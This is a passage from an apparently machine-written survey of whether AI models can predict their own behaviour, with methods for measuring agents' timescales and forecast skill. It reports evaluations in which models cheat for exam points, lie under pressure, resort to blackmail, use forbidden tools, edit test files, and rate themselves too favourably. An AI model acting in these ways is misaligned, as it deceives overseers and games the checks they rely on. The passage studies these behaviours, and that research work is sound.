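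The forecasts from exact items may reflect a little self-knowledge. After the researchers allowed for the average behaviour of other models, these forecasts still had a partial correlation of 0.12 with the model's behaviour, which came mainly from demographic bias and sycophancy. The correlation could also reflect general information in the items that the other models' average behaviour did not capture.

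Larger models didn't do detectably better. On the four evaluations suitable for comparison, the frontier models' plain self-reports were better by 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17. That interval is too wide to rule out a modest improvement.

### How much there is to know about one model

A model can't show self-knowledge on a behaviour that is the same in every model. To estimate how much of the variation belongs to the individual model, Blandfort and Pawar calculate

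$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2,$$

where $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of other models, and $c$ is the noise ceiling. Dividing by $c$ corrects for noise in the model's measured rates, and squaring gives the share of the variation that the other models explain. If $r_{\text{pool}}$ is 0.6 and $c$ is 0.8, the model-specific share is $1 - 0.75^2$, or about 0.44.

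The share ranged from about 0.04 for exam accuracy to about 0.97 for policy violations at the simulated airline help desk. The next table shows the average correlations behind this contrast, alongside the two main forecasts from exact items.

| Behaviour | Other models' behaviour | Model's own forecast | Forecast for AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating for points on an exam | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
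| Answering exam questions correctly | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Abandoning a correct answer under pushback | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Transferring an airline customer to a human | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Favouring a demographic group | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Blackmail, leaks or letting a person die | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
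| Breaking airline policy | −0.09 | 0.11 | −0.09 |

Different models find the same exam subjects hard, so a model's failure to show self-knowledge on exams is weak evidence that it has none. The airline policy test leaves far more room for self-knowledge, but it is weak for other reasons. The models saw only the start of a long interaction, and the test had only seven conditions. Two unrelated lists of seven rates typically have a correlation of about 0.41, positive or negative, by chance.

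Demographic bias is more informative because it has a model-specific share of about 0.76 and 33 conditions, and the model sees the whole decision it would face. But asking about the model itself did no better than asking about agents in general.

The share is only an upper limit on what a model could predict about itself, since it may be unable to report some of its stable quirks. The share also depends on which other models are in the pool. Noise in the pool's average can lower $r_{\text{pool}}$ and make the share look larger, because the formula corrects only for noise in the target model's rates.

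### Self-reports that are too favourable

Asking models about themselves did change the level of their forecasts. Across the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models forecast rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for agents in general, and 9 points lower with the exact items. Plain self-reports averaged 19 points below the measured rates, and 42 points below on the evaluation of forbidden tools.

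On exam accuracy, where a high rate reflects well on the model, the models' self-reports were 7 points higher than their answers about agents in general, so they weren't simply giving lower numbers for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar therefore describe the shift as flattering, although they added this analysis after seeing the test results.

They recommend the general question because its average bias is smaller. But errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average, so forecasts with a small average bias can still be inaccurate. When forecasts were made from a description alone, the average absolute error was 27 points for the general question and 25 for the personal one. On cheating for points, forecasts from the general question were 31 points too high, while self-reports were 2 points too low. An engineer who needs a reliable rate should correct either kind of forecast against measured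 behaviour, and she shouldn't be reassured if her agent gives itself a lower rate than it gives other agents.

### Classifiers that see only the input

An experimenter can also test whether the input alone is enough to predict the answer. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) applied this control to tests in which a model predicts labels derived from its own hidden states. In one such test, by Ji-An and colleagues, the model reads short descriptions of everyday actions, some of them unethical. Each description has a label that depends on the model's internal activity, and the model has to predict the labels of new descriptions. Success would not show that the model has access to that activity if the labels could be predicted from the descriptions alone.

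But the labels also matched the meaning of the text. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe that reads the internal activity. The probe's output still depended on the hidden states but no longer followed the ethical content, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the most common label. Another version of the test took its labels from the main directions in which the internal activity varied. In that version, a simple classifier matched or beat the model, though the classifier used only the input embeddings, which are the numbers that represent the words before the network's layers process them.

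In a related test, models had to predict how strongly they held a fact when the prompt contradicted it. Llama 3 70B chose the correct level, out of three, 46% of the time. A classifier was correct 50% of the time using only the embeddings of two names from the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome".

The engineer could use the same control by training a small classifier on past jobs to predict from each job's description whether her agent edited the tests. If the classifier forecasts new cases as well as the agent does, the descriptions are enough to explain the agent's accuracy. If it does worse, the result is less conclusive, because a better classifier, or one trained on more data, might match the agent.

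Singh and colleagues argue that a model introspects in a strong sense only if it has privileged access and also represents something about its own internal states, such as the fact that an answer was a guess. Self-simulation doesn't meet the second condition, because it needs only the model's usual processing. On this view, Binder's experiment could show privileged access without showing that a model monitors itself.

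They make a similar point about Lindsey's experiment with planted concepts. In their version, some trials used a prompt to make the model obsessed with a concept, without directly altering its internal activity. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an internal intervention in these trials too. The two models may have been detecting only that something was unusual, but this doesn't establish what happened in the Claude models Lindsey tested.

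### Comparing predictors at equal cost

An outsider with unlimited access to a model could predict it perfectly by copying it. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes computation in its definition of introspection. A process counts as introspection if it gives information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process that uses no more computation and is available to a third party without special knowledge.

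Song and colleagues were responding to a looser definition of introspection in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), by Comşa and Shanahan. Under that definition, a model introspects if it describes an internal state accurately and the state itself helped cause the description. For example, a model might write a sentence and infer from its style whether its sampling temperature was high. Song and colleagues compare this to a patient who correctly reads their own temperature off a thermometer that a nurse could also read.

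In their experiments, four GPT and Gemini models nearly always reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a request for a factual sentence, largely regardless of the actual setting. The researchers found that the models judged their own temperature no more accurately than they judged other models'. Accuracy was no better than chance in either case, so the experiment shows that these models failed at this task but provides little evidence about tasks on which they succeed.

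The equal-computation rule excludes a model that works through a whole task before forecasting its answer, because an outsider could run the model with the same computation. A strict reading might even exclude Binder's short tasks, since anyone can send Llama the original prompt and look at the second character of its answer, which takes little more computation than asking for a forecast. Song and colleagues still cite Binder's result as evidence of privileged access, so they may not count running the model as a rival method. The rule is easier to apply to agents. An agent would clearly pass if it could use 50 tokens to forecast the result of a three-hour run better than any outsider could with the same computation.

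### Explanations that help others predict

A model might reveal something about itself without making a forecast. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps other models predict its next. A model might decide whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. Another model then predicts the first model's answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The measure is

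$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, it has removed a quarter of the errors. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors. But for 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let four men die instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men.

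To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced the model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The original explanations removed more errors, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points depending on the family. This advantage appeared in all five families, including Gemma 3, which has no hidden reasoning. However, the substitutes provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of an explanation's value came from information that another model could supply. Because the substitutes came from other families, the experiment doesn't show whether an explanation from a closely related model would have worked just as well.

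### Why the results differ

*Me, Myself, and π* reported that models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, while Blandfort and Pawar found almost no such advantage. Neither comparison used finetuning, so finetuning doesn't explain the difference. The experiments on correctness and prompt edits also showed that finetuning doesn't reliably produce an advantage.

Weaker controls may explain part of it. *Me, Myself, and π* compares a model's score with the average score of other models, so a model can beat the average and still score below the best of them. The paper includes no question about AI models in general and no test for similarity. Its overall result also includes the secret-word task, on which a model could do well just by making the same word associations each time.

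The choice of target probably matters more. A general theory of assistants can't explain why the second word of an answer varies between models, and a model may determine that word in its first few steps of processing. Lying under pressure is a more general tendency, and is easier to predict from knowledge of other assistants. This would also explain why Binder's models did well on short answers and badly on stories.

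The difference seems to come from the kind of property being predicted, rather than from predicting a rate over many answers instead of a single answer. In the exact-item method, Blandfort and Pawar asked for a separate forecast on each of up to 20 items and averaged the forecasts, so a model that could forecast its response to each item would also have got the rate right. In their finetuning experiment, models that learned to predict details of their next answer barely improved at predicting these rates.

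No experiment has yet varied the target while keeping the models and controls the same. A tester could show several models the same questions and have them forecast both the second word of their answer and whether they would back down if challenged. For each target, the tester could compare a model's forecasts with those of a close relative, the average forecast of unrelated models, and the model's own answers about AI agents in general. If models had an advantage in predicting themselves only for the second word, the difference in targets would explain the disagreement. If a close relative predicted the second word equally well, the similarity between the two models would be the better explanation.

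## The timescales of an AI system and how to measure them

An AI system has many timescales. A model settles the second word of an answer within a few tokens, while its tendency to back down when challenged may last for months, until the provider replaces the model. A forecast of that tendency can therefore stay useful for much longer than a forecast of the word. The timescale that matters for a test is that of the quantity being predicted: the time or number of steps over which it changes appreciably or stops depending on the system's present state.

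The engineer's coding agent has at least three timescales. Its next word depends mostly on the last few lines of text, and the next file it opens depends on recent tool results. The share of jobs in which it edits the test files depends on the model and its harness, and hardly at all on what happened an hour ago.

### From one token to a new set of weights

| Scale | What stays fixed | What changes |
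|---|---|---|
| Token | Weights, prompt, earlier text | One more token |
| Answer | Weights, prompt, settings | The text of the answer |
| Tool step | Weights, harness, task | Files, tool results, the history the model reads |
| Task | Weights, harness | The job and its files |
| Session | Weights, harness | The conversation, summaries of it, memory files |
| Model version | Often only the product's name | Weights, and sometimes the harness |
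| Training round | Usually the network's design | Weights |

The timescales overlap. A session can contain one task or fifty, and a round of finetuning may take only a few hours but can change behaviour at every other timescale.

Seconds are a poor unit for most of these scales because the time depends on how fast the provider serves the model. A quantity that changes over about 2,000 tokens takes 40 seconds to change at 50 tokens per second and 10 seconds at 200. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* doesn't report how long agents take, explaining that the time varies greatly with the provider and the agent's setup. A tester should therefore count tokens or steps and record the serving speed separately. Clock time still matters when something outside the agent runs at its own speed. If a build server takes ten minutes, a model served four times as fast may complete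 four times as many steps before the result arrives.

### Autocorrelation

Suppose the engineer logs how many tokens her agent writes at each tool step, and finds wordy stretches and terse ones. The autocorrelation at lag $k$ is the correlation between the count at one step and the count $k$ steps later:

$$\rho(k) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_t, x_{t+k})}{\mathrm{Var}(x_t)}.$$

If the autocorrelation at lag $k$ decays exponentially, $\rho(k) = e^{-k/T}$, where $T$ is the timescale in steps. An autocorrelation of 0.8 at lag 1 gives $T = -1/\ln 0.8$, or about 4.5 steps. If the agent wrote 1,000 tokens more than average in its latest step, the best linear forecast is 800 above average for the next step and about 110 for ten steps ahead.

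Neuroscientists use the same measurement to compare parts of the brain. In 2014, John Murray and colleagues studied recordings from several areas of the monkey cortex, made while the animals waited for a task to begin. They correlated the number of times a neuron fired in one short interval with the number in later intervals, and fitted the curve

$$\rho(k) = A\left(e^{-k/T} + B\right)$$

to each area. Timescales were generally shorter in sensory areas than in prefrontal ones. The constant $B$ allows for correlation that doesn't fade within the recording, such as a difference that lasts for the whole trial. An agent's log needs this term too, because some runs are wordy from beginning to end.

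Fitting the whole autocorrelation curve is safer than estimating $T$ from a single lag. Suppose half of the variation in a quantity has a timescale of 2 steps and the other half has a timescale of 50. The autocorrelation at lag 1 is 0.79, which would suggest a timescale of 4.3 steps and a correlation of 0.01 at lag 20. The actual correlation at lag 20 is 0.34. A tester who used only the first lag would wrongly conclude that the present doesn't help predict the agent 20 steps ahead.

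Trends can also look like slow memory. An agent's input tends to grow at every step as its history accumulates. Suppose it grows by 500 tokens a step over 60 steps, with independent random variation around that trend at each step (standard deviation 3,000 tokens). The autocorrelation at lag 1 will be about 0.85, even though a deviation from the trend at one step doesn't help predict the deviation at the next. Murray and colleagues avoided this problem by correlating across repeated trials, which removes any trend the trials share. The engineer can do the same with repeated runs by subtracting each step's average across runs from the value at that step in every run.

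Short records make timescales look too short. To calculate an autocorrelation, the tester subtracts the record's own average, and in a short record that average follows the slow movements she is trying to measure. For a simple process with exponential decay, the estimate at lag 1 is too low by roughly $(1+3\rho)/n$, where $n$ is the number of steps. If the true timescale is 20 steps, $\rho(1)$ is 0.95, but a record of 50 steps will on average give about 0.87, which corresponds to a timescale of about 7 steps. If an agent finishes in 50 steps, the tester can't get a longer record, so she has to pool many runs and subtract averages calculated from the pool.

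### How quickly identical starts drift apart

A tester can compute an autocorrelation from a log alone. If she can also copy the agent, with its files and history, she can directly measure how long its current state affects its behavior. For example, she could make 20 copies at step 10, let them continue, and compare each pair after every step. How she measures the difference between two runs should depend on what is being predicted. If she wants forecasts of which files the agent will open, she could use the share of opened files that the two runs don't have in common.

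For comparison, she needs the distance between separately started runs of the same job. Suppose separate runs differ in 60% of their files, and the copies differ in 20% after five steps, 45% after fifteen and 54% after thirty. If she sets the threshold at 90% of the distance between separate runs, or 54%, the divergence time is thirty steps. Beyond that, the state at step 10 adds little to what she can infer about the files from the job description. Runs of different jobs would be the wrong comparison because the copies share a task and might never differ that much.

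For a chaotic system, a tester can estimate the Lyapunov exponent, the growth rate $\lambda$ in the formula that Ganguly uses, from two trajectories that start very close together:

$$\lambda \approx \frac{\ln d_t - \ln d_0}{t},$$

where $d_0$ is the distance between them at the start and $d_t$ the distance after time $t$. In the exact definition, which *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) gives, the starting distance shrinks towards zero and the time grows without limit. The Lyapunov time is $1/\lambda$, the time over which a small difference grows by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. If two states differ by 0.001 and ten steps later by 0.008, $\lambda$ is $\ln 8/10$, or 0.21 per step, and the Lyapunov time is 4.8 steps. At that rate the difference reaches 0.1 after about 22 steps.

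The difference can't grow exponentially for long, because two trajectories can only get so far apart. The usual remedy is to repeatedly move the second trajectory back towards the first. In a simulation of automated bidders, *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) starts a second trajectory at a distance of $10^{-8}$ from the first, measures the distance between them every 0.5 time units, and then restores the original distance without changing the direction. The exponent is the average growth rate over 2,000 time units, leaving out the first 200.

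This procedure requires control over the system's state. A tester who has only a record of past states can instead find two moments when the system was in nearly the same state and compare what followed. *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this with the parameters of learning agents over successive training updates. The method ignores pairs of moments that are close together in time, since their states are similar only because little has happened in between. A developer could use it to measure how sensitive training is to small differences, if the record is long enough for the system to return close to earlier states.

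Runs of a language model don't separate as smoothly as the formula suggests. In *Chaos in reason* (2026), Jaca, Török and Benedek made tiny random changes to the numbers that represent a prompt, generated text without random sampling, and compared the internal states for each newest token. Nearby trajectories moved apart in sudden jumps, and the distance between them stayed bounded. A likely reason for the jumps is that a small change in the scores has no effect on the text until it changes which token ranks first, after which the two runs continue from different text. The thousand answers about Richard Feynman fit this pattern, since they were identical for 102 tokens and then diverged over his birthplace.

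For such a system, an average growth rate is less useful than the point at which each pair of runs first differs. If every token had the same small chance $q$ of causing a split, the share of pairs still identical after $k$ tokens would be

$$(1-q)^k \approx e^{-qk}.$$

At $q = 0.005$, half of the pairs would have split after about 138 tokens. In practice, pairs split mostly at tokens where two candidates are nearly tied, so the tester should plot the measured share of split pairs instead of assuming a constant $q$. She should also measure when the prediction target diverges, because two runs that write "Let me search" and "Let me check" may still open the same file.

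A positive growth rate over a limited time doesn't prove chaos either. *Nonequilibrium Phases of Repulsive Self-Attention* (2026), which simulates a simplified form of the attention mechanism in language models, includes two records in which the estimated growth rate was positive even though the disturbance had shrunk to the limits of the computer's precision. The paper doesn't classify them as chaotic based on that estimate alone.

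### Time constants in the design, and step tests

Sometimes the design states a timescale. Some recurrent networks update their hidden state $h$ by mixing in a new value $x$ at each step:

$$h' = (1-\alpha)h + \alpha x, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\Delta t}{\tau + \Delta t},$$

where $\Delta t$ is the length of the step and $\tau$ the time constant. With $\tau = 30$ and steps of length 1, about 37% of the old state is left after 30 steps and 4% after 100. In the small agent of *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, the time constants start at 5, 30 and 100, though training can change them. The stated value is only a first guess at the timescale of the behaviour, because the new value $x$ can itself depend on the old state and keep information alive for longer.

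A language model has no such constant, but the software around it, called the harness, often imposes limits with a similar effect. Text outside the context window, the stretch of text the model can read at once, can't affect the next token directly. The harness may replace old history with a summary when the window is nearly full, or end a run after a fixed number of tool calls. These limits act abruptly. An instruction can affect the agent at full strength for 80 steps and disappear at the 81st because the summary left it out. An autocorrelation computed from the first 60 steps wouldn't reveal this cutoff, so a tester should read the harness's settings before fitting any curves.

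Control engineers, who design systems such as thermostats and autopilots, often find a system's time constant, $T$, by experiment. They change an input suddenly and record how the output responds. In the simplest case, the output covers a fraction $1-e^{-k/T}$ of the distance to its new level after $k$ steps, which is 63% at $k = T$ and 98% at $k = 4T$. Suppose the engineer's agent writes 200-word messages and she tells it to be brief. If the messages eventually settle at 50 words and the third one after her instruction has 105, the time constant is about three messages, and the change is nearly complete after twelve. A language model may also obey at once, and then the response has no measurable time constant.

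Engineers use such measurements to choose how far ahead a controller should look. In model predictive control, the controller repeatedly forecasts the behavior of the system it is steering and uses the forecast to plan its next actions. A common rule is to make the prediction horizon long enough to cover most of the time the system takes to settle after a change. If the horizon is much shorter, the controller misses delayed effects of its actions, while a much longer horizon adds computation, usually with little benefit.

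### Drift across sessions and versions

In a long session, the weights stay the same, but the model reads more and more of its own earlier output. A tester can measure the effect by copying the conversation at intervals and asking the copies a fixed set of questions. If $p_0$ is the distribution of answers at the start and $p_k$ the distribution after $k$ turns, the drift is

$$D(k) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_k(i) - p_0(i)|.$$

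For a yes-or-no question, the drift is the change in the rate of yes answers. If a model agrees to skip the tests in 30% of copies at the start and 45% after 100 turns, the drift is 0.15. With 50 copies at each point, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of nearly 10 percentage points, so a drift of 0.15 could still be chance. The tester also needs several different conversations, because a single one might contain an argument about testing, and the result would then combine the effect of that argument with the effect of length.

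An AI system usually changes abruptly between versions, because the new weights arrive all at once, so the relevant timescale is the interval between releases. METR added measurements of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 to its page between 4 February and 10 April 2026. Those are measurement dates, not release dates, but a forecaster asked in February about "the current model" in May would probably have been predicting the behavior of a model they had never seen. The question should name a version or say that it includes any successor.

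Success rates can change substantially over several versions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 23% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March 2026, and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Predictions made in October using the March success rates as base rates would have been more than 20 percentage points too low for both groups.

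### How fast ability changes

METR's time horizon allows a more general estimate of this kind of change. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on most of 170 tasks, which ranged from a second to 30 hours of human work. They ran each agent about eight times per task and fitted a curve for its chance of success:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

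Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the agent's time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance of success is 50%. The horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how long the agent takes, since an agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. The timescale of the ability is therefore the horizon's doubling time, not the horizon itself.

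From 2019 to early 2025, the time horizon doubled about every 207 days. METR (2026) found almost the same long-run doubling time, 196 days, with a revised task set. Growth has since sped up. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. It put the time horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

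This growth can make a self-prediction test useless within two years. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter than the horizon for 50%. A factor of five corresponds to a slope of $\beta = \ln 4/\ln 5$, or about 0.86. With that slope, an agent with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, and an agent with a horizon of 27 hours succeeds on about 94%. To forecast its results well, the first agent has to tell which tasks it will complete, but the second can get an expected Brier score of 0.05 by forecasting 94% on every task.

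Tasks near an agent's time horizon are much better for testing self-prediction. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved around a third of tasks that were 90 minutes to 3 hours long, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of solving each task in the mixed third, a predictor that knew its chance of success on every task would have an expected Brier score of 0.083. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25, so the predictor's skill score relative to that baseline would be 0.67.

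Success depends on the kind of work as much as on its length. OpenAI's 46% on tasks of two to four hours is far below 94%, and assuming the same slope, it implies a time horizon of two to three hours on the company's own research. Success also varied by task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models. It is therefore reasonable to expect success on nearly all one-hour tasks like METR's, which are self-contained and have checkable answers, but not on nearly all one-hour tasks in general. The growth rates agree more closely than the time horizons do. If the slope from 2025 still holds, OpenAI's two pairs of figures imply doubling times of 4.0 and 3.3 months, close to METR's 3.6.

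Reanalyses of METR's data also support the growth rate of time horizons more than the horizons' absolute values. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people. Upper limits are especially uncertain when a model solves nearly all of the longest tasks. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its older task set, which is why it needed newer, harder tasks.

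Difficulty for AI systems also doesn't rise by the same amount each time human time is multiplied by the same factor. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relationship between human time and difficulty, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A tester who wants tasks that an agent sometimes fails should therefore run a pilot and choose tasks by measured success, using human time only as a rough guide.

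The doubling time also shows how quickly a record of past jobs goes out of date. At the current rate, the time horizon grows by a factor of 3.2 in six months, which raises a success rate of 50% to about 73%, using the slope from 2025. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would have risen to about 62%. The pace may itself be changing. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was already going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. An engineer who upgrades her agent with each release should give last month's jobs much more weight than last spring's when she calculates a base rate.

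## How a horizon that is too short or too long distorts accuracy

Suppose the number of tokens that the engineer's agent writes at each step rises and falls with a timescale of 20 steps. If she asks for the count one step ahead, the agent can repeat its latest count and be nearly right. If she asks for the count 200 steps ahead, the latest count doesn't help, and the best the agent can do is give its long-run average. Both forecasts take little skill, but the error will be small at one step and large at 200.

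Weather forecasters have long had this problem, because tomorrow's temperature is easier to predict than next week's. *Forecast Verification*, a guide from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, therefore separates accuracy from skill. Accuracy is how closely a forecast agrees with the outcome. Skill is accuracy relative to a reference forecast that takes no expertise. The reference is usually persistence or "climatology", the long-run average for the place and time of year, which is equivalent to the base-rate baseline. Forecasters measure skill with the same score that the engineer used for her agent's odds of success. *Quantile Regression, Variational Autoencoders, and Diffusion Models for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) applies this score to wind forecasts and explains that a perfect forecast scores 1, one that only matches the reference scores 0, and a worse one scores below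 0.

### One timescale and two baselines

A simple model shows how the horizon affects both baselines. The error formulas are standard in weather forecasting, but applying them to an AI system's timescale is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose a quantity has a constant mean and variance, and its autocorrelation over $h$ steps is $r = e^{-h/T}$, where $T$ is the timescale. Errors below are mean squared errors divided by the quantity's variance.

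The base-rate baseline has an error of 1, because the variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The persistence baseline has an error of $2(1-r)$, the average squared difference between two values with correlation $r$. The best forecast from the present value, which multiplies its distance from the mean by $r$, has an error of $1-r^2$, so its skill scores against persistence and the base rate are

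$$1-\frac{1-r^2}{2(1-r)} = \frac{1-r}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-\frac{1-r^2}{1} = r^2.$$

The table gives the results for a timescale of 20 steps.

| Horizon in steps | $r$ | Persistence error | Best forecast's error | Persistence error removed | Base-rate error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2% | 90% |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 11% | 61% |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 20% | 37% |
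| 14 | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.75 | 25% | 25% |
| 20 | 0.37 | 1.26 | 0.86 | 32% | 14% |
| 40 | 0.14 | 1.73 | 0.98 | 43% | 2% |

A tester who uses only one baseline can make the same forecaster look excellent or useless by changing the horizon. One step ahead, the best forecast removes 90% of the base-rate error but only 2% of the persistence error. At 40 steps, it removes 2% of the base-rate error and 43% of the persistence error. Murphy (1992) writes in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* that forecasters generally agree that the more accurate of the simple methods should be the standard. In the model, that is persistence while $r$ is above 0.5 and the base rate below that. The share of the stronger baseline's error that the best forecast removes peaks at 25%, where $r = 0.5$ and the horizon is $T\ln 2$ (about $0.69T$), or 14 steps for the token count.

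At very long horizons, the persistence error approaches 2, because the present value predicts no better than a random past value. Its typical size is then $\sqrt{2}$ times that of the base-rate baseline. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts user guide (ECMWF, 2015) gives the same limit, with persistence errors levelling off 41% above those of a climatological average.

In *WeatherBench* (2020), a benchmark for weather models, the errors of persistence and the average for the calendar week cross at a horizon between one and two days. If the weather followed the model above, its timescale would be between 1.4 and 2.9 days. The benchmark also shows that a base rate can be too crude. For one variable, the typical error three days ahead was 936 for persistence, 1,075 for a single average over all dates, and 816 for the weekly average. A forecast with an error of 850 would beat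 persistence and the single average but not the weekly average. The engineer can similarly improve her base rate by averaging over jobs of the same type.

### Why beating both baselines does not show self-knowledge

The best forecast in the table is only the present value moved towards the average, which anybody with the agent's log could calculate without knowing anything else about the agent. This forecast beats both baselines at every horizon, so an agent that also beats them may have learned nothing about itself beyond its latest count and its average.

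Murphy's paper describes a stronger standard, the best weighted combination of persistence and climatology. In the model, this combination is the best forecast, so the best forecast has a skill score of zero against it at every horizon. Murphy expected skill scores for many weather forecasts to fall if forecasters adopted this standard. Barnston (2010) describes seasonal forecasts that use a similar method, damped persistence, for sea temperatures outside the tropics. The method shrinks a departure from the average to 37% of its size after three months. Knaff and Landsea (1997), in *An El Niño–Southern Oscillation Climatology and Persistence (CLIPER) Forecasting Scheme*, combined persistence, climatology and the recent trend to predict El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific. They called this the optimal "no-skill" forecast and intended it as a baseline for more sophisticated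 methods.

If the engineer's agent forecasts its token count 14 steps ahead with an error of 0.60, its error is 40% lower than the base rate's but only 20% lower than damped persistence's. The 20% reduction needs explaining, and it might come from the agent's knowledge of its own plans or from a pattern in the log that another model could also find. Giving the same log to another model would help separate these explanations.

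The persistence formula also shows why a forecast can correlate fairly well with outcomes and still be poor. Any unbiased forecast that varies as much as the outcomes has an error of $2(1-r)$ times the base-rate error, where $r$ is its correlation with the outcomes. At a correlation of 0.5, the two errors are equal, and ECMWF accordingly treats a correlation of 50% as the point where a forecast is no better than the climatological average. Moving each forecast towards the average by the best amount would bring its error below the base-rate error, but only by a fraction $r^2$. That is about 6% at a correlation of 0.24, the average Blandfort and Pawar found when models saw the exact test items.

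### Five steps ahead for fast and slow states

*Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration* shows how a short horizon favours quantities that change slowly. Ying Xie built a small agent to find food and avoid predators in a simulated world. Its hidden state has three levels, with initial time constants of 5, 30 and 100. A module forecasts this state five steps ahead and learns a score for how predictable each level is. The scores were higher for slow levels than for fast ones.

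This ordering could come from inertia alone. By the update rule for this network, a level with time constant $\tau$ keeps a share $\tau/(\tau+1)$ of its old state at each step of length 1. After $k$ steps, the share left is

$$\left(\frac{\tau}{\tau+1}\right)^k.$$

The next table gives this share for the initial time constants, and the skill scores of the best forecast assuming the correlation $r$ equals the share left. That assumption would be exact if the new values at each step were random and unrelated to the old state.

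| Time constant | Left after 5 steps | Persistence error removed | Base-rate error removed | Left after a horizon equal to the time constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 30% | 16% | 40% |
| 30 | 85% | 8% | 72% | 37% |
| 100 | 95% | 2% | 91% | 37% |

Over a horizon of five steps, the slowest level hardly changes, so copying its present state gives an accurate forecast, while the fastest level replaces 60% of its state. A tester using raw error, or skill against the base rate, would conclude that the agent knows its slow level best. Skill against the stronger baseline gives the reverse order: the best forecast beats that baseline by 16% at the fast level, 8% at the middle one and 2% at the slow one. The same forecaster, with the same information, produces both orders, so neither measures how well the agent knows itself.

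If the tester instead asks for forecasts 5, 30 and 100 steps ahead, each level keeps between 37% and 40% of its old state. Built-in inertia would then not explain a large difference in skill between the levels.

The calculation leaves out several features of the real agent. The time constants are only starting values, and the length of a step varies at random between 0.5 and 2, averaging about 1. Each level also reads a slow memory that averages over roughly the last hundred steps, so even the fast level can hold information for longer than its time constant implies. The calculation also ignores the agent's inputs, such as a danger zone that sweeps across the world every 200 time units and gives the agent a regular signal to follow. Inertia could therefore produce the reported ordering, but the calculation doesn't prove that inertia explains all of it. Xie reaches a similar conclusion and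 attributes the ordering to the architecture, since slow levels change less at each step.

A comparison with persistence would be particularly informative here because the forecasting module compresses the 96 numbers of the hidden state into 16 before it makes its forecast, so it can't simply copy them all. On the slow level, a plain copy might beat the trained module. Testing longer horizons would also require freezing the network's weights. The training program updates them every 50 steps, so a forecast 100 steps ahead would cross two updates, and the network would have changed by the time the forecast could be checked.

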